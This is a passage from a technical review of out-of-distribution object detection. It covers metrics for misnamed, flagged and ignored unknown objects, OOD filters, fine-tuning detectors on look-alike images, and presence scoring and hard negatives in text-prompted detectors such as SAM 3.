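Every category that is not on the near list counts as far, including some that seem to belong on the list. In COCO, bananas are far even though apples are near. Knives are far in COCO but near in OpenImages. Trucks are far, although PASCAL-VOC has classes for cars and buses. Giraffes are also far, although detectors in two of the earlier tests reported them as horses.

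These entries probably make the difference between near and far look smaller than it is. If detectors mostly ignore cutlery and fruit, those objects lower the error rate of the near set, while giraffes and trucks raise the rate of the far set. Separate results for each category would show whether this happens.

### Three outcomes for one object

The detectors in this test have no "unknown" class. An object can be flagged as unknown only if the detector draws a box on it and an OOD filter then rejects the box. Montoya and colleagues set each filter to accept 95% of the boxes on ID images, as in the VOS benchmark. Each labelled unknown object then has one of three outcomes:

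- **Flagged:** a box overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.5, and the filter rejects it.
- **Misnamed:** a box overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and keeps its ID name.
- **Ignored:** no box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the object.

Let T be the number of flagged objects, M the number of misnamed ones and D the number of ignored ones. Let F be the number of flagged boxes that match no labelled unknown object. Then

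unknown recall = T / (T + M + D)

nOSE = M / (T + M + D)

unknown precision = T / (T + F)

M is the older metric A-OSE, and nOSE is A-OSE normalized. Montoya and colleagues left out wilderness impact because it needs images that also contain known objects.

Suppose a set contains 100 labelled unknown objects. The filter flags 15 of them, the detector misnames 20, and the other 65 get no box. Unknown recall is then 0.15 and nOSE is 0.20. If the filter also flags 10 boxes that match no labelled object, unknown precision is 15/25, or 0.60.

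Without the filter, all 35 objects with a box would keep a wrong name, and nOSE would be 0.35. No filter could raise recall above 0.35 with this detector, because the other 65 objects have no box.

nOSE is narrower than a count of hallucinated detections. If the detector draws a "horse" box around the zebra's head only, the IoU is below 0.5 and the zebra counts as ignored. A "horse" box on bare grass doesn't affect nOSE either. M-HOOD would count both boxes as errors.

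### Results by set and detector

Montoya and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR with up to a dozen filters each. The table uses the MSP filter because it ran on all three detectors. Each cell gives the percentages of labelled unknown objects that were misnamed (nOSE), flagged (unknown recall) and ignored. The ignored percentage is 100 minus the other two.

| Image set | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
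|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 33.5 / 10.2 / 56.3 | 32.3 / 11.0 / 56.7 | 2.9 / 20.8 / 76.3 |
| COCO, far | 15.2 / 5.2 / 79.6 | 18.7 / 5.7 / 75.6 | 2.3 / 5.1 / 92.6 |
| COCO, farther | 3.3 / 1.9 / 94.8 | 4.6 / 1.0 / 94.4 | 15.4 / 11.8 / 72.8 |
| OpenImages, near | 28.4 / 6.1 / 65.5 | 26.2 / 7.6 / 66.2 | 24.6 / 6.9 / 68.5 |
| OpenImages, far | 9.7 / 2.9 / 87.4 | 13.8 / 3.1 / 83.1 | 10.8 / 5.3 / 83.9 |
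| OpenImages, farther | 2.4 / 1.7 / 95.9 | 4.0 / 1.2 / 94.8 | 7.2 / 10.1 / 82.7 |

For Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, nOSE falls from about 30% on the near sets to less than 5% on the farther ones. The detectors ignore most unknown objects in every set, and on the farther sets these two ignore about 95%. Averaged over detectors, the filters flag about 14% of the unknown objects in the near sets. On the farther sets, the average is about 3% for filters that use the class scores and about 9% for those that use only the detector's internal features.

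nOSE fell for YOLOv8 because the detector drew boxes on fewer of the distant objects, so the fall doesn't show that it handles them better. Among the objects it did box, the share that kept a wrong name was between 75% and 82% in all six sets, so the filter was no better at catching distant objects than near ones. For Faster R-CNN, this share was similar on the near and far sets and dropped to about 60% on the farther ones. The filter helped somewhat there, but missing boxes still account for most of the decline in nOSE.

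A detector can therefore have a low nOSE and still miss nearly all the labelled objects. LaRD, a filter that compares the network's internal features with those of ID objects, lowered YOLOv8's nOSE to 0.0% on the farther OpenImages set, but the detector still missed 95% of the labelled objects.

RT-DETR does not follow the pattern. The version trained on BDD100K misnamed 15.4% of the objects in the farther COCO set, far more than the 2.9% that the PASCAL-VOC version misnamed in the near COCO set. Montoya and colleagues had started both versions from a network pre-trained on COCO. That network had already learned to find zebras, beds and laptops, even though the detector's final list of classes left them out. This may explain why the BDD100K version ignored only 73% of the objects in the farther COCO set, while the other two detectors ignored about 95%.

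Pre-training may also explain why RT-DETR misnamed so few objects in the near and far COCO sets while performing much like the other detectors on OpenImages. Its training data may have included some of the test images, because the images that the group added to the near and far sets came from COCO's training set. The RT-DETR results on COCO are therefore a poor guide to how that design handles objects absent from its training data.

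### The filter matters as much as the detector

With Faster R-CNN on the near COCO set, nOSE ranged from 14.3% with the GEN filter to 44.6% with the worst filter. GEN adds up √(p(1 − p)) over the class probabilities p, and this sum grows as the detector becomes less certain. The sum is 0.6 for a box with probabilities of 0.9 for "horse" and 0.1 for "cow", and 1 for an even split.

The same filter flagged no objects in that set with RT-DETR, leaving nOSE at 23.8%. KNN showed the opposite pattern, with an nOSE of 0.8% on RT-DETR and 39.6% on Faster R-CNN. Montoya and colleagues found no filter that was best for every detector or at every distance. An nOSE value therefore applies to a particular pair of detector and filter.

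### Flagged boxes with nothing labelled underneath

Unknown precision falls sharply on the farther sets. For Faster R-CNN with MSP, it was 65% on near COCO images, 50% on far ones and 18% on farther ones. On OpenImages, it was 60%, 53% and 15%. On the farther sets, more than four-fifths of the boxes the filter flagged matched no labelled object.

Montoya and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture of camels in which the detector misses the animals and reports a car that isn't there. If the filter rejects the "car" box, AUROC and FPR95 count that as a success because the box was wrong. The new measures also take into account that the flagged box lies on no labelled object and that the camels went undetected.

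Precision should be read with recall, because a filter can be precise and still miss almost every unknown object. The Mahalanobis filter, which measures distance from the nearest class average, had 100% precision for Faster R-CNN on far COCO images but flagged only 0.1% of the unknown objects.

### Why AUROC and FPR95 miss the pattern

AUROC and FPR95 do not change consistently from near to farther objects. With MSP on the COCO sets, the AUROC of Faster R-CNN rose with distance, from 73.8 to 77.3 to 80.0, while that of YOLOv8 fell from 85.2 to 81.4 to 69.4. For RT-DETR, it fell with distance on COCO and rose on OpenImages. According to an appendix to the paper, these measures generally make distant objects look easier to distinguish, but the figures better fit the main text, where no clear trend is reported across families of filters.

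The two kinds of measure can also rank systems differently. On near COCO images, with energy filters, Faster R-CNN trained with VOS had an AUROC of 90.0, compared with 86.5 for the ordinary detector. Yet the VOS version misnamed more of the unknown objects, 20.5% against 16.0%, and flagged almost the same share, 24.6% against 24.8%. It put boxes on more unknown objects, so more of them ended up with a wrong name despite its better filter score.

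Across all the results, AUROC and FPR95 correlated moderately with nOSE, unknown recall and average precision for unknown objects (between 0.56 and 0.70 in absolute value), but Montoya and colleagues found no correlation with unknown precision. The older measures therefore give some indication of how well a system finds unknown objects, but not of how many of its flagged boxes lie on one.

### Easier to find, easier to misname

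Near-OOD images are harder for image classifiers than far ones, and *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark with 3.1 million images, still grades its OOD images by difficulty as near, far and extreme. This pattern applies only partly to detectors. They misname near objects more often than far ones, but they also find near objects more easily and usually draw no box around a far object.

A detector has to locate several objects in one picture, and Montoya and colleagues hypothesize that this locating step may be what helps it find near unknown objects. This agrees with how Faster R-CNN learns objectness, since a zebra shares more with the listed classes than a kite does. However, no experiment in the paper isolates the locating step.

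Object size could also explain part of this pattern. Near objects such as zebras, bears and beds tend to fill much of a photograph, whereas far objects such as kites and frisbees are often small, and detectors miss small objects more often. The published dataset records the area of each labelled object, so one could compare near and far objects of equal size. Until someone does, the results show that detectors miss most of the far objects in these images, but not that unfamiliarity alone is the reason.

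The step from far to farther is even harder to interpret because the detector's training set changes along with the test images, from everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) to road scenes (BDD100K). The BDD100K detectors were also less accurate on their own classes, with an mAP between 31 and 33, compared with 49 to 70 for the PASCAL-VOC detectors. A road detector may miss a sofa because sofas are unlike cars, or because its training images didn't show the inside of a house.

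### Labels and thresholds

Montoya and colleagues name incomplete labels as the main limitation of their measures. If the detector draws a box on an unlabelled lamp and the filter flags the box, the evaluator records a false positive even though the filter was right. This may explain part of the low precision on the farther sets. They therefore recommend keeping AUROC and FPR95, which need no labels for the unknown objects, alongside the new measures.

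*NEST* (2026), a paper on detectors that label unfamiliar objects "unknown", takes the same view of precision and explains that work in its field reports recall because labels are sparse. But it points out that boxes matching no labelled object do not lower recall, so a detector that covered the picture with a dense grid of "unknown" boxes would find almost everything. *NEST* therefore compares detectors at the same average number of "unknown" boxes per image. It considers sparse labels sufficient for A-OSE, which only requires a known name on a labelled unknown object. The same applies to nOSE if it is read as a rate for the kinds of object that annotators chose to label.

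Montoya and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on the confidence threshold, and they suggest lowering it so that more boxes reach the filter. In the example with 100 objects, suppose a lower threshold produces boxes on 20 of the 65 ignored objects, and the filter flags 9 of these and accepts 11. Recall rises from 0.15 to 0.24, but nOSE also rises, from 0.20 to 0.31. Whether this is an improvement depends on which does more harm, overlooking an object or misnaming it.

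The benchmark can't show how a road detector handles objects that look like cars or pedestrians, because all of its images for BDD100K are in the farther sets. Wu and colleagues did build a near set for BDD100K, and both Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR reported many more false boxes on it than on the far set. The nOSE of 2% to 5% for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 on the farther sets is therefore an average over mostly unrelated objects, and it may be much too low for look-alikes on a road.

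## Lowering the count: filters and fine-tuning on look-alike images

Wu and colleagues tried both an OOD filter and fine-tuning to reduce the false boxes on their M-HOOD images. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that makes the detector less likely to draw such boxes. For the zebra, a filter changes the label "horse" to "ood" but keeps the box, while a fine-tuned detector may report nothing.

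### Comparing each box with stored examples

The filter they settled on is KNN (k-nearest neighbours), which comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), a paper on image classifiers. In a detector, it works as follows:

1. The software runs the detector on ID images and stores the features of each box, scaled so that each list of numbers has length 1.
2. For a new box, it scales the features in the same way and measures their distance from every stored list.
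3. It takes the k-th smallest of these distances, r_k.
4. If r_k is above a cut-off, it relabels the box "ood".

Suppose a new box has the features (3, 4). Their length is 5, so the scaled features are (0.6, 0.8). The store holds (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lie at distances of 0.28, 0.63 and 0.89. With k = 2, r_k is 0.63, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 rejects the box. With k = 1, r_k is 0.28, so the filter accepts the box because of one similar example.

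Unlike VOS, KNN makes no assumption about how the features of a class are spread. It also adds little overhead, which Wu and colleagues measured at 0.30 milliseconds of delay and 4 MB of memory.

The filter's usual cut-off accepts 95% of ID boxes and rejects the rest, so a correct "pedestrian" box can become an "ood" box. The harm depends on whether the rest of the system treats an "ood" box as an obstacle or discards it. Lee and colleagues found that the share of ID boxes rejected also varies with box size and position.

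The group's earlier filter, the box abstraction monitor (BAM), stores ranges of feature values instead of examples. The idea goes back to *Outside the Box* (2019). In its simplest form, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of each feature on ID images and flags anything outside those ranges. If a feature ran from 0.2 to 0.9 on ID images, the monitor would flag a value of 1.1. A single set of ranges can enclose a lot of space that contains no ID examples, so later versions sort the features into clusters and give each cluster its own ranges, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains. *LoRA-BAM* (2025), which applies the method to language models, widens the ranges until 95% of ID inputs fall inside. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance.

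With fine-tuned YOLOv10 detectors, BAM let through fewer near boxes than KNN in the PASCAL-VOC test (49% against 57%), but more boxes in the other three tests.

### Training look-alikes as background

For fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues collected about 2,000 photographs from Caltech-256, an older image collection in which each picture usually shows one main object. They call these images proximal OOD, meaning that the objects resemble the ID classes without belonging to them. A language model suggested the categories, and similar classes such as "cat" and "dog" could share them. The group then trained the detector for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on its original training images and the new ones together, treating everything in the new images as background. The classification loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

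L = L_ID + λ · L_prox

L_ID is the ordinary loss on the original images, L_prox is the loss on the look-alikes, and λ sets how much the look-alikes count.

Suppose that zebras are among the look-alikes. For a region that should be background, the usual penalty on a class score p is −log(1 − p). A "horse" score of 0.63 on a zebra gives a penalty of 0.99, and a score of 0.05 gives a penalty of only 0.05. The original images still contain labelled horses, so the network is also penalized if it gives low scores to everything. It can reduce both penalties by relying less on features that horses and zebras share, such as four legs and a pasture, and more on features that distinguish them. Other animals with the shared features, such as camels, should then get lower "horse" scores too, even if the new images contain no camels.

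The look-alikes give the network examples of background just outside the known classes, which ordinary training lacks. Consistent with this, the average confidence of YOLOv10's boxes on near images fell from 0.46 to 0.29 during fine-tuning. On PASCAL-VOC images, maps of the features behind each detection also showed less activity in the background afterward, which suggests that the detector relied less on typical surroundings.

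RT-DETR needed no change to the procedure, but Faster R-CNN did. Its first stage only ranks regions, so the detector has to reject regions using the second stage's background score, which the software can no longer ignore. Wu and colleagues froze the layers that extract general features and trained only the two stages that propose and classify regions. They penalised errors on look-alikes ten times as heavily as errors on ID images.

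### What each step contributes

These are the counts for the YOLOv10 detector trained on BDD100K, with the reduction in the total:

| Version | Near boxes | Far boxes | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 701 | 666 | 1,367 | |
| KNN filter | 363 | 371 | 734 | 46% |
| Fine-tuned | 133 | 85 | 218 | 84% |
| Fine-tuned, with KNN filter | 80 | 47 | 127 | 91% |

As the table shows, Wu and colleagues achieved an 84% reduction with fine-tuning alone, far more than with the filter alone, and 91% with both. In the abstract of the journal version, the 91% reduction is attributed to the new training method, which "operates independently of external OoD detectors", although reaching that figure also required the filter.

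The 91% reduction also depends on how the group set the filter's cut-off. KNN accepted 80 of the 133 near boxes, or 60.15%, which is the FPR95 that Wu and colleagues list for KNN after removing untypical ID objects from the ID set. The other three counts for YOLOv10 with both steps match their listed FPR95 figures in the same way. Using their FPR95 figures for all ID objects would leave 93 near boxes and 57 far ones, a reduction of 89%. For PASCAL-VOC, the same change would leave 264 boxes instead of 194, a reduction of 81% instead of 86%. The stricter cut-off behind the published counts must also reject more than 5% of all ID detections, because the filter tends to reject the removed objects.

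The other detectors improved too, though not by the same amount. Each figure below is the reduction in near and far boxes combined.

| Training set | Detector | KNN filter | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | YOLOv10 | 55% | 67% | 86% |
| PASCAL-VOC | Faster R-CNN | 47% | 48% | 72% |
| PASCAL-VOC | RT-DETR | 32% | 51% | 78% |
| BDD100K | YOLOv10 | 46% | 84% | 91% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 50% | 85% | 91% |
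| BDD100K | RT-DETR | 39% | 68% | 82% |

Fine-tuning helped more on BDD100K than on PASCAL-VOC with all three detectors, possibly because of a shortcut. BDD100K consists of road scenes filmed from cars, whereas the look-alike images and the M-HOOD test images are ordinary photographs. A detector trained on BDD100K could therefore lower its count of false detections by learning to report fewer objects in any picture that does not look like the view from a car. This shortcut would help less on PASCAL-VOC, which is itself made up of ordinary photographs. Wu and colleagues did not test for the shortcut, but one could do so by pasting unknown objects into road scenes and counting the false boxes again.

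The published filter scores appear to contain a copying error. For BDD100K, the FPR95 figures for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR are identical to four decimal places for all seven filters. With RT-DETR, KNN accepted 525 of 967 near boxes and 240 of 426 far ones, which gives exactly the printed 54.29% and 56.34%. With Faster R-CNN, it accepted 207 of 394 near boxes and 167 of 242 far ones, or 52.5% and 69.0%, so the printed figures belong to RT-DETR. The reductions in the table above do not depend on these figures, but KNN was chosen over the other filters for Faster R-CNN on road scenes because of them, so that choice is hard to check.

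Fine-tuning reduced YOLOv10's accuracy only slightly. On BDD100K, mAP fell from 26.3 to 25.6, consistent with the loss of about one point that Wu and colleagues describe. It dropped further at first, then mostly recovered over the 20 epochs. The hallucination count fell sharply in the first epoch and settled at about 20% of its original level, while the version they selected for their results had 16%. They tracked the count on the test images throughout. If they also used it to choose that version, the published result slightly overstates the improvement.

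All these results come from the group that devised the method, and no other group appears to have published a replication by October 2026.

### How close and how many

If look-alikes help because they lie near the boundary of the known classes, closer ones should help more. Wu and colleagues tested this with YOLOv10 on BDD100K. They used CLIP to rank candidate categories by similarity to each ID class, comparing either category names or example pictures. They then fine-tuned the detector on 500 images from the three closest or the three farthest categories per class, plus the 2,000 ID images on which the original detector made the most errors.

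| Look-alikes used | Near boxes | Far boxes | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified detector) | 770 | 574 | 26.3 |
| Closest by name | 143 | 60 | 24.6 |
| Farthest by name | 226 | 108 | 25.2 |
| Closest by picture | 233 | 89 | 25.0 |
| Farthest by picture | 239 | 132 | 25.3 |

The categories closest by name gave the lowest counts on both sets but also lowered mAP the most, by 1.7 points. When categories were ranked by picture, the near counts for close and far categories differed by only six boxes, which could easily be chance. Training on even the farthest categories removed about 70% of the near boxes. So most of the benefit came from training on any unknown objects as background, and closeness added to it. The shortcut described above would produce the same pattern, because every set of look-alikes consisted of ordinary photographs.

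The count also depends on the source of the look-alikes. With the 2,000 error-prone ID images, replacing Caltech-256 with Objects365, a larger collection, lowered the near count from 170 to 118 and the far count from 63 to 55. The mAP fell from 24.9 to 24.3, two points below the unmodified detector's.

Fine-tuning can also target a known fault, such as the road detector's false reports of horses as pedestrians. Wu and colleagues collected about 1,000 images each of horses, monkeys and cattle, fine-tuned the detector on 100 images of each animal and tested it on the rest. False pedestrian detections in the horse images fell from more than 1,000 to about 300, and those in the monkey and cattle images also fell by more than 70%.

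A second experiment varied the number of horse images used for fine-tuning and counted false boxes on 1,500 other horse images. The count fell by more than 60% with 64 images and by more than 80% with 200. Further images made little difference. A developer who discovers this kind of fault after release could therefore reduce it with a small set of images. However, the fine-tuning and test images both came from OpenImages, so the gain may be smaller for horses filmed from a car.

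### The obstacle without a box

The main objection to this kind of fine-tuning is that it lowers the count by making the detector ignore unknown objects. When a car's detector reports a horse in the road as a pedestrian, the label is wrong, but the detection can still trigger the brakes. If the fine-tuned detector treats the horse as background, there is one fewer hallucination to count, but also no detection to trigger the brakes.

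With the unmodified YOLOv10 on BDD100K, KNN flagged 338 of the 701 near boxes as "ood" and left 363 with a wrong name. After fine-tuning, it flagged 53 and left 80 with a wrong name. Hallucinations fell by 283, but boxes marking something as unknown also fell, by 285. Some of the lost boxes will have been duplicates or boxes on empty background, so not all of them represent missed obstacles. M-HOOD has no labels to show how many do, and in FindMeIfYouCan detectors ignored most unknown objects even without this training.

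Whether the objection matters depends on the detector's purpose. A camera that counts birds doesn't need to report bird-shaped plants. In a car, suppression is safer if another part of the system detects obstacles of any kind, but M-HOOD tests the detector alone.

Fine-tuning might also make the detector ignore known objects. Wu and colleagues tested two difficult kinds, objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and objects with more than half their area covered by another box, and found no noticeable fall in mAP or recall for either. However, they point out that the detector already performed poorly on these objects. Its mAP before fine-tuning was 2.8 for small objects and 6.6 for partly covered ones, so it could not have fallen much.

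This check also doesn't cover known objects that resemble the new background images. A detector trained to ignore horses might become worse at finding a person on horseback, and one trained to ignore monkeys might miss a crouching child. A mean over all classes could hide such losses, especially in classes with few examples. The check doesn't cover unknown objects in the road either, because it includes only ID classes.

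### Giving unknown objects a class of their own

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) start from this objection in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, arguing that the rest of the system cannot act on an object that never receives a box. Their method, SynOE-OD, also fine-tunes a detector on unfamiliar objects, but labels them as an extra class instead of background.

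To make the training images, the researchers asked ChatGPT to suggest objects that would be unusual in a street, then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to paint them into road scenes. The generator sometimes painted nothing or repainted the car it was meant to replace, so a second detector, Grounding DINO, checked each object and corrected its box. The main training set has 10,702 images with 15,604 generated objects. Because these objects appear in road scenes, the detector being trained cannot recognise them by the type of photograph alone, but it could still learn to spot traces of the image generator.

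The group then tested the detector on real objects in three sets of photographs. For comparison, they trained one detector on the ID classes alone and another with VOS, and counted any box on an unknown object as a find, whatever the box's label. Each cell gives the share of unknown objects found and the number of false boxes.

| Test set | ID classes only | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% / 144 | 2.9% / 17 | 85.2% / 471 |
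| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% / 6,772 | 39.8% / 2,359 | 57.3% / 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% / 3,932 | 17.3% / 921 | 64.6% / 2,565 |

SynOE-OD found far more objects than the ordinary detector on RoadObstacle and LostAndFound, but it still drew many false boxes, about one for every correct box on RoadObstacle and two for every correct box on LostAndFound. On the third set, RoadAnomaly, whose pictures come from the web and look less like the training scenes, it found slightly fewer objects than the ordinary detector but drew less than a fifth as many false boxes.

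VOS found the fewest objects in every set. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, its invented examples only affect how the detector classifies boxes it has already proposed, so they do not train it to find new objects.

SynOE-OD scored about two points of mAP lower than the same detector trained on ID classes alone. The drop was 1.2 points for cars but 3.5 for bicycles, which were rarer in the training images and had sometimes been painted over by the image generator. Using only a quarter of the edited images kept most of the benefit and reduced the drop to 0.4 points.

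These results show that a detector can learn to report unfamiliar objects with about the same drop in mAP as when it learns to ignore them. The results cannot be used to rank SynOE-OD against the method of Wu and colleagues, because the detectors, images and measures all differ.

### Rejecting the whole image

A system can also reject an entire image as too unfamiliar to rely on. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, prefer this to judging single boxes because they consider unfamiliarity poorly defined for a box. Unless every pixel of the training images is labelled, nothing separates an unknown object from background. A whole image can be classified by whether it contains objects of the known classes.

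Their method takes the three most confident boxes in an image, subtracts each score from 1 and averages the results. If the average is above a cut-off, the system rejects the image and can pass it to a person. For the zebra photograph, with boxes at 0.63, 0.41 and 0.30, the average is 0.55. For a clear picture of three horses, with scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, it is 0.08. Using only the top boxes works better because most detectors also produce dozens of weak ones. With Faster R-CNN, AUROC was 94.1 for the top three and 84.1 for all boxes.

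Near images were harder than far ones here too. With Faster R-CNN trained on everyday photographs, AUROC was 83.7 on unfamiliar objects from Objects365, 97.6 on plants and animals from iNaturalist, and 99.8 on house numbers. The test used 45,000 ID and 110,000 OOD images.

Oksuz and colleagues chose the cut-off without using any OOD images. They blacked out the labelled objects in validation images and used the results as stand-ins for OOD images. This worked better than setting the cut-off to accept a fixed 95% of ID images. A score that combines the share of ID images accepted with the share of OOD images rejected rose from 83.2 to 87.7.

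The system rejects an image under this rule if no box has a high score, as when the detector finds nothing in a picture of a zebra. Fine-tuning on look-alikes might therefore work well with the rule, because lower scores on unknown objects make rejection more likely, although neither group tried the combination. But the system would also reject a picture of an empty road, which produces no confident boxes either. And if three clearly visible cars share the road with the zebra, their high scores lead the system to accept the image without reporting the zebra. The OOD images in the test contain no known objects, so the results do not cover such mixed scenes.

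In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) train a monitor to recognise images in which the detector has missed a person. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image when they differ too much. They set the cut-off to wrongly reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

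On COCO, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all images and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. The detector itself did not improve, since it still missed the same people in the rejected images, but a rejection can prompt the system to slow down or ask for help. When Zimmermann and colleagues used KNN distances to reject images instead, YOLOv8 found only 65.1% of the people in the accepted images. A distance-based filter can accept an image because it resembles the training images, even if the detector misses a person in it.

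## Detectors prompted by text: SAM 3 and requests for absent objects

Some newer detectors have no fixed list of classes. The user types a phrase, such as "horse" or "yellow school bus", and the software draws a box around each object that matches. Whether the zebra is unknown then depends on the request. A box on the zebra is a correct detection if the user typed "zebra" or "animal", but a hallucinated one if the user typed "horse", because the picture contains no horse.

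*Grounding DINO* (Liu et al., 2023) presented a detector of this kind that reached an average precision of 52.5 on COCO without training on COCO images. The detector does less well when the requested object is missing. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) reports that when it was prompted with phrases such as "pink stain" for pictures in which nothing matched, it returned many boxes, mostly large ones that covered most of the objects in view. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports the same weakness. For a test that requested several classes per picture, its researchers switched to OWLv2, another text-prompted detector, which produced fewer false boxes but missed more objects.

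According to *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), models that locate a described object work as if the object were always present. If every training phrase matches something in the picture, the network has no examples where the right answer is no box. *Bottom Up Top Down Detection Transformers for Language Grounding* (2021) had already added the names of absent classes to its training prompts for this reason. Models that answer questions in words make a similar mistake, and *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found it in all ten models it tested.

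### A presence score for the whole picture

Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, has a separate score for whether the requested thing is in the picture at all. As Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAM 3*, the model takes a short noun phrase and returns a box and an outline for every matching object. Internally, 200 candidates each predict a box and a score. An additional element, the presence token, estimates the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image, and all 200 candidates share this estimate:

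score of a box = p(box matches the phrase | phrase applies to the image) × p(phrase applies to the image)

If the user requests "horse" for the zebra photograph, the best candidate might have a conditional score of 0.9, because the zebra is the most horse-like thing in view. With a presence score of 0.2, the final score is 0.18, below a threshold of 0.5.

Carion and colleagues separated the two factors because recognising an object may take context from the whole picture, whereas placing a box is a local task. A candidate that has to do both may do each less well.

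The product resembles the score in the original YOLO and has a similar weak point. When a training phrase matches nothing in the image, training corrects only the presence score and does not push the candidates' scores down. If the presence score is then wrongly high for a picture of a zebra with no horses, the zebra may well get a "horse" box. When a real horse stands beside the zebra, the presence score is rightly high, and the candidate's own score has to exclude the zebra. Training does cover this case, because it corrects the candidates' scores whenever the phrase matches something.

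SAM 3 handles one phrase at a time. If a user requests both "zebra" and "horse", it doesn't compare the two names and can assign both to the same animal.

### Hard negatives: absent things that resemble present ones

To learn when to return nothing, SAM 3 needs training phrases for absent things. "Refrigerator" is an easy one for the zebra photograph. Carion and colleagues also collected hard negatives, which are absent things that an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly "found". They produced them in three steps:

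1. Starting from a phrase that does describe something in the image, such as "gray Siamese cat", the software looks up related entries in a catalogue of 22.4 million concepts. This gives candidates such as "tabby cat", "dog" and "Chihuahua". A language model adds names of things that look similar.
2. The current version of SAM 3 searches the image for each candidate. If it finds nothing, the software drops the phrase as too easy.
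3. If SAM 3 does find something, the software checks where. It keeps the phrase only if the result largely overlaps the Siamese cat, since a result elsewhere could be a real dog.

Hard and easy negatives correspond to near and far objects. Evaluators change the pictures to test a detector with a fixed class list, but they can test a text-prompted detector by changing the name and keeping the same picture. For the zebra photograph, "horse" is a near request and "refrigerator" is a far one. This could allow a cleaner comparison than M-HOOD or FindMeIfYouCan, in which near and far images may also differ in the size and number of their objects. However, the main results for SAM 3 don't provide that comparison because they pool hard and easy phrases.

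The third step also favours false detections that overlap a named object. A "bird" box on green foliage, like those that Wu and colleagues traced to misleading context, would not overlap one unless somebody had labelled the foliage. The software would then drop "bird" from the hard negatives for that picture, even though the detection was false.

### Measuring presence

Carion and colleagues test whether SAM 3 returns something when it should. For each pair of an image and a phrase, they check whether it returned any object with a confidence above 0.5 and whether the thing was really there. This gives the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN), which they combine in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

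MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An MCC of 1 means every answer was right, and 0 means the answers were no better than chance. Suppose a test has 100 phrases for present things and 500 for absent ones, and the detector returns boxes for 90 of the present things and 50 of the absent ones. The MCC is 0.70. If the detector returns boxes for only 25 of the absent things, the MCC rises to 0.80.

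This measure avoids two problems with the M-HOOD count. Ten false boxes on one image count as a single error, and a detector that never returns anything gets no credit, because the numerator is zero.

A second measure, an F1 score, is calculated only for phrases that match something and reflects how well the predicted outlines fit the real objects. The overall score is the product of the two measures. The table shows two experiments with separate, shortened training runs, so only rows from the same experiment are comparable.

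| Experiment | Version | Presence (MCC) | Outlines (F1) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives per image | 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| | 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| | 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| | 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |
| Presence score | Without | 0.77 | 65.4 | 50.7 |
| | With | 0.82 | 63.4 | 52.2 |

Hard negatives made the model better at deciding whether an object was present and left the quality of its outlines almost unchanged. The first five hard negatives per image brought three-quarters of the gain. The presence score had a smaller effect, raising the MCC by 0.05 while the F1 score for outlines fell by two points.

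The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use. In the public version of this test, 84.4% of the phrases describe something absent, and many are deliberately difficult. Users probably make fewer such requests.

The finished SAM 3 had an average MCC of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people. The gap was wider, 0.76 to 0.95, on a part of the test in which some phrases differ from the truth by one word, such as "red rose" for a pink rose. Replacing the presence score with the judgement of a larger language model, fine-tuned to check the pictures, raised the score on this part to 0.91. Most of these errors were therefore avoidable and did not come from unclear phrases.

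People disagree about what is present, as they did over dining tables. The human score of 0.94 is optimistic because it uses the best match among several people's answers. On a smaller set of images, taking the best match gave an MCC of 0.99, while comparing two randomly chosen people's answers gave 0.87.

Carion and colleagues also ran other text-prompted detectors. These are the results for boxes:

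| Detector | Average precision on COCO | Overall score with absent phrases included |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 45.7 | 3.4 |
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 16.9 |
| LLMDet | 55.6 | 6.8 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 |

LLMDet almost matches SAM 3 on COCO but does far worse on the new test. Average precision hardly penalises low-scoring false boxes, so it can hide a detector's tendency to report them. But the new test's overall score also depends on how well a detector handles unusual phrases and places its boxes, so the gap doesn't measure false boxes alone. SAM 3 also had the advantage of training on data from the pipeline that supplied the test.

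### Using SAM 3 to check another detector

A text-prompted model can also serve as an OOD filter for a detector with a fixed list. The SAM3-O2D2 filter of Görnhardt and colleagues works as follows:

1. The ordinary detector reports its boxes, for example "horse" and "cow" on the zebra.
2. SAM 3 searches the same image for each class name that the detector reported, here "horse" and then "cow".
3. For each of the detector's boxes, the software looks for SAM 3 boxes of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.2.
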